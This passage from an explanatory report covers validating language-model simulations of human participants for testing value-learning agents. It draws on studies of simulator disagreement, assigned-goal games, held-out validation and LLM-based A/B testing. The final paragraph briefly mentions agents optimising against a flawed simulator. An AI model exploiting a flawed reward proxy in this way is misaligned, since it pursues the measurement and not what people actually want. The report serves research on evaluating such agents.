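| Teach people to apply the model | 10 | Better | Better |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Better | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly better | No significant change |

Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was enough to move people's answers towards the summed-reward model. Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers chose a question to make people think about where the van ended up, but it significantly improved only the fit of the regret model. A simulated person that matches people's answers to one question may therefore not match their answers to another.

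P., a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed a standard benchmark based on assigned goals (*All of P.'s Comments + Replies*). Researchers would record beginners trying to maximise their score in a video game. The agent would see what the players saw and did, but not their scores, and would then play in their place. The players would have to be clearly imperfect, because otherwise an agent could do well by copying them. In a harder version, the agent would join the game as a second player, alongside a program trained to imitate the human, and try to raise the human's score. The researcher Lawrence Chan replied that papers on inverse reinforcement learning already include similar tests, at least with AI players, and that suitable recordings of people playing Atari games exist.

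As with the Minecraft blueprints, when people are assigned a goal, their choices show how they pursue it, not what they value for themselves. Players may also bring their own values into the game. Someone who hates the idea of running over a sheep will avoid it for that reason as well as for the $50, and the researchers can't separate the two motives. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which was reasonable for their purpose but left only people who had apparently accepted the assigned goal.

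### Comparing several simulators

Experiments with people are slow, so a researcher might first check whether several simulators agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether disagreement reveals which estimates are wrong. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries. The real answers came from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys.

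Zerhoudi averaged the six simulators' results to estimate the share of people in a country who chose a particular answer, and the difference in that share between two countries. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than 10 percentage points. Disagreement was the average distance between the individual simulators' results and their mean.

To measure how well disagreement picks out wrong estimates, Zerhoudi used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong estimate has more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong estimates have disagreements of 12, 9 and 4 points, and two right ones have 6 and 3. The wrong estimate has more disagreement in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

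The AUC was 0.71 for single countries and 0.87 for differences between countries. Errors that all the simulators share help explain the gap. Suppose 40% of people in France and 30% in Japan would choose an answer, but all six simulators estimate 60% and 50%. Because the simulators agree, the researcher can't tell by comparing them that both estimates are 20 points too high. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the error, so the estimated difference of 10 points is correct.

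Zerhoudi calculated that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six simulators, so disagreement between the simulators can't reveal it. About two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country and cancels when countries are compared, but the rest varied by country and remains. Estimates of the differences between countries were still wrong by 16.6 percentage points on average, compared with 19.9 for estimates of single countries.

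If part of the error is the same everywhere, a researcher should be able to measure it in some countries and remove it in others. Zerhoudi calculated the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, where the average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Subtracting errors taken from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6, so the correction had captured something specific to each question. The correction requires real answers to the same questions from somewhere. It also did not make disagreement between simulators a better warning sign, because subtracting the same amount from every simulator's estimate leaves the distances between them unchanged.

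Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to check first than what to trust. Of the differences between countries that could be clearly judged from the data, 63.7% were wrong. Zerhoudi then set aside the fifth of all differences with the most disagreement, as if sending them to human participants. Of the remaining differences that could be clearly judged, 54.8% were still wrong.

Running one simulator many times cannot replace comparing several simulators. For five of the six models, variation between runs identified wrong estimates of differences barely better than guessing. On questions with ordered answers, such as "very good" to "very bad", the model whose answers varied least between runs also had the largest error.

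In this study, simulators answered single survey questions on behalf of whole countries, and no agent estimated what an individual wanted. Simulators used to train agents could also share errors, such as being too cooperative. Testing two agents with the same simulator would cancel such an error only if it affected both agents equally, which Zerhoudi says researchers would have to check. The effect was unequal in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, where one simulator rated two assistants the same and another rated them almost ten points apart.

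### Holding out some kinds of simulated people

Robotics researchers often randomly vary the friction, weights and lighting in a simulation so that a robot trained in it is less likely to depend on one exact set of conditions. Researchers can vary simulated people in the same way, then test the agent on kinds of people that were not in its training.

Results depend heavily on which people or questions a test holds out. In the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, how well assistants coped with unfamiliar builders depended on which builders they had trained with. Zerhoudi's signal worked almost as well on a separate set of 24 questions, with an AUC of 0.86 for differences between countries. But in a further analysis of questions with ordered answers, testing on one held-out country at a time gave AUCs from 0.62 for Lebanon to 0.84. The average over held-out groups can therefore be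 high even if the method hardly works for one of them.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such a test precise for simulators. The researcher first lists every situation of interest, for example by combining different numbers of players and budgets in an economic game. They then collect human answers for a random sample of these situations, using one part of the sample to choose the simulator's instructions and the other to measure its accuracy. This gives a valid estimate of accuracy across the whole list, with a margin of error, even if the language model has memorised some of the situations. The estimate doesn't cover situations that aren't on the list.

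Real people never exactly match the simulated people a researcher designs. An agent trained on simulated travellers who plan three or five steps ahead would probably pass a test on those who plan four, without being ready for a traveller who always picks the first flight on the page. If the researcher anticipates such travellers, adding some to the training mix should make the agent more cautious. Suppose X is always listed first and a tenth of travellers pick the first flight 80% of the time, whatever they value. After three choices of X, the correct probability that the traveller cares about price is 88%, compared with 97% if no travellers choose this way. If half of them do, it is 65%. The researcher still has to find out from real people which mix is right.

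In *alignment and deep learning*, an online discussion of training one agent on many kinds of simulated user, a commenter objects that what the agent learns might not carry over to humans. The person proposing the plan hopes that testing on a variety of other agents will help. These tests should expose an agent that has learned the habits of a few simulated people, but not a wrong assumption that the researcher built into all of them.

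### Setting the acceptable error in advance

No simulator will match people exactly, so before researchers see the human results, they should decide how large an error they can accept. Otherwise, they may choose a limit that their simulator happens to meet. Zerhoudi set a limit of 10 percentage points in advance for this reason, and did not base it on how precise the human data were.

Many researchers instead check whether the difference between simulated and human results is statistically significant. This rewards them for collecting poor human data. In the table, a simulator differs from the human result by 7 percentage points in two studies. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample.

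| Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Statistically significant? | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 to 9 points | Yes | Yes |
| 12 points | −17 to 31 points | No | Unclear |

The simulator fails the usual test in the precise study and passes it in the vague one. With a fixed limit, the simulator passes in the precise study and the vague study is inconclusive, as were almost half of Zerhoudi's comparisons between countries. For an agent that estimates values, the limit could be the most regret a researcher will accept when the agent helps real people with an assigned goal.

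### Why agreement with past studies does not certify a new one

Even a simulator that meets the limit on past studies may fail on a new one. One of the two main reasons Hullman and colleagues give is that a language model's training data may have included reports of the past studies, so the model could repeat their results without being able to predict new ones. They cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new material.

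Second, a simulator's errors may be linked to what a researcher wants to study. Suppose supporters of two equally large political parties both give $10 to charity on average, but a simulator estimates $11 for one party and $9 for the other. Its overall average is right, but it shows a $2 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. This is the opposite of Zerhoudi's cancelling errors, which distort the average but not the comparison. Hullman and colleagues also describe an attempt to repeat 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none.

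They recommend combining simulated answers with new human ones instead of replacing them. One method calculates

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group)

where λ sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose 40% of 100 real people agree with a statement, compared with 55% of their simulated versions and 57% of 10,000 other simulated people. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 57) = 42%. The simulator's tendency to agree too often cancels, and what remains is its evidence that the 100 people were slightly untypical.

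Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far brought only a small benefit. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have. Hullman and colleagues point out that once researchers have enough human answers to measure the simulator's bias, those answers may suffice without the simulated ones.

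Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, reach a similar conclusion about A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows people one of two versions of a product. In their analysis, the researcher can learn a formula that converts simulated answers into human ones, and this formula gives the right effect if two conditions hold. First, the simulated answer and what the researcher knows about the person must together capture everything about how the change affects people. Second, the relationship between simulated and human answers must be the same in the new test as in the data used to learn the formula.

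Past experiments can refute the first condition, but they can't confirm it for a change nobody has tried. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which a new change affects people in a way the simulator doesn't capture. The formula underestimates the true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. The illustration is not very clean, because the formula was already off by 0.12 on an old effect of only 0.30. But the argument holds without it, because old data can't contain reactions to something new.

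Persson and colleagues also used 417 real tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two most flexible conversion formulas raised the estimated drop to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues say these formulas close the gap because the remaining difference is not statistically significant. But the estimates are only 62% and 68% of the real effect, and whether that is close enough depends on a limit set in advance.

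Their practical advice is to run a small human pilot and choose its size by weighing its cost against the cost of a wrong decision:

expected loss = (people in the pilot × cost per person) + (users affected × loss per user × chance that the estimate is too far off)

If a wrong decision would cost 10 cents for each of a million users, the total loss would be $100,000. A pilot with 1,000 people at $2 each costs $2,000, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than two percentage points. The pilot should be larger when the change is less like those in the past data.

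Each training update in effect produces a new agent. Zerhoudi warns that tests on fixed questions don't cover what happens when an agent optimises against a flawed simulator, the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. A simulator that was accurate for last month's agent may therefore be inaccurate for this month's, and researchers would need to repeat the human pilot as the agent changes.
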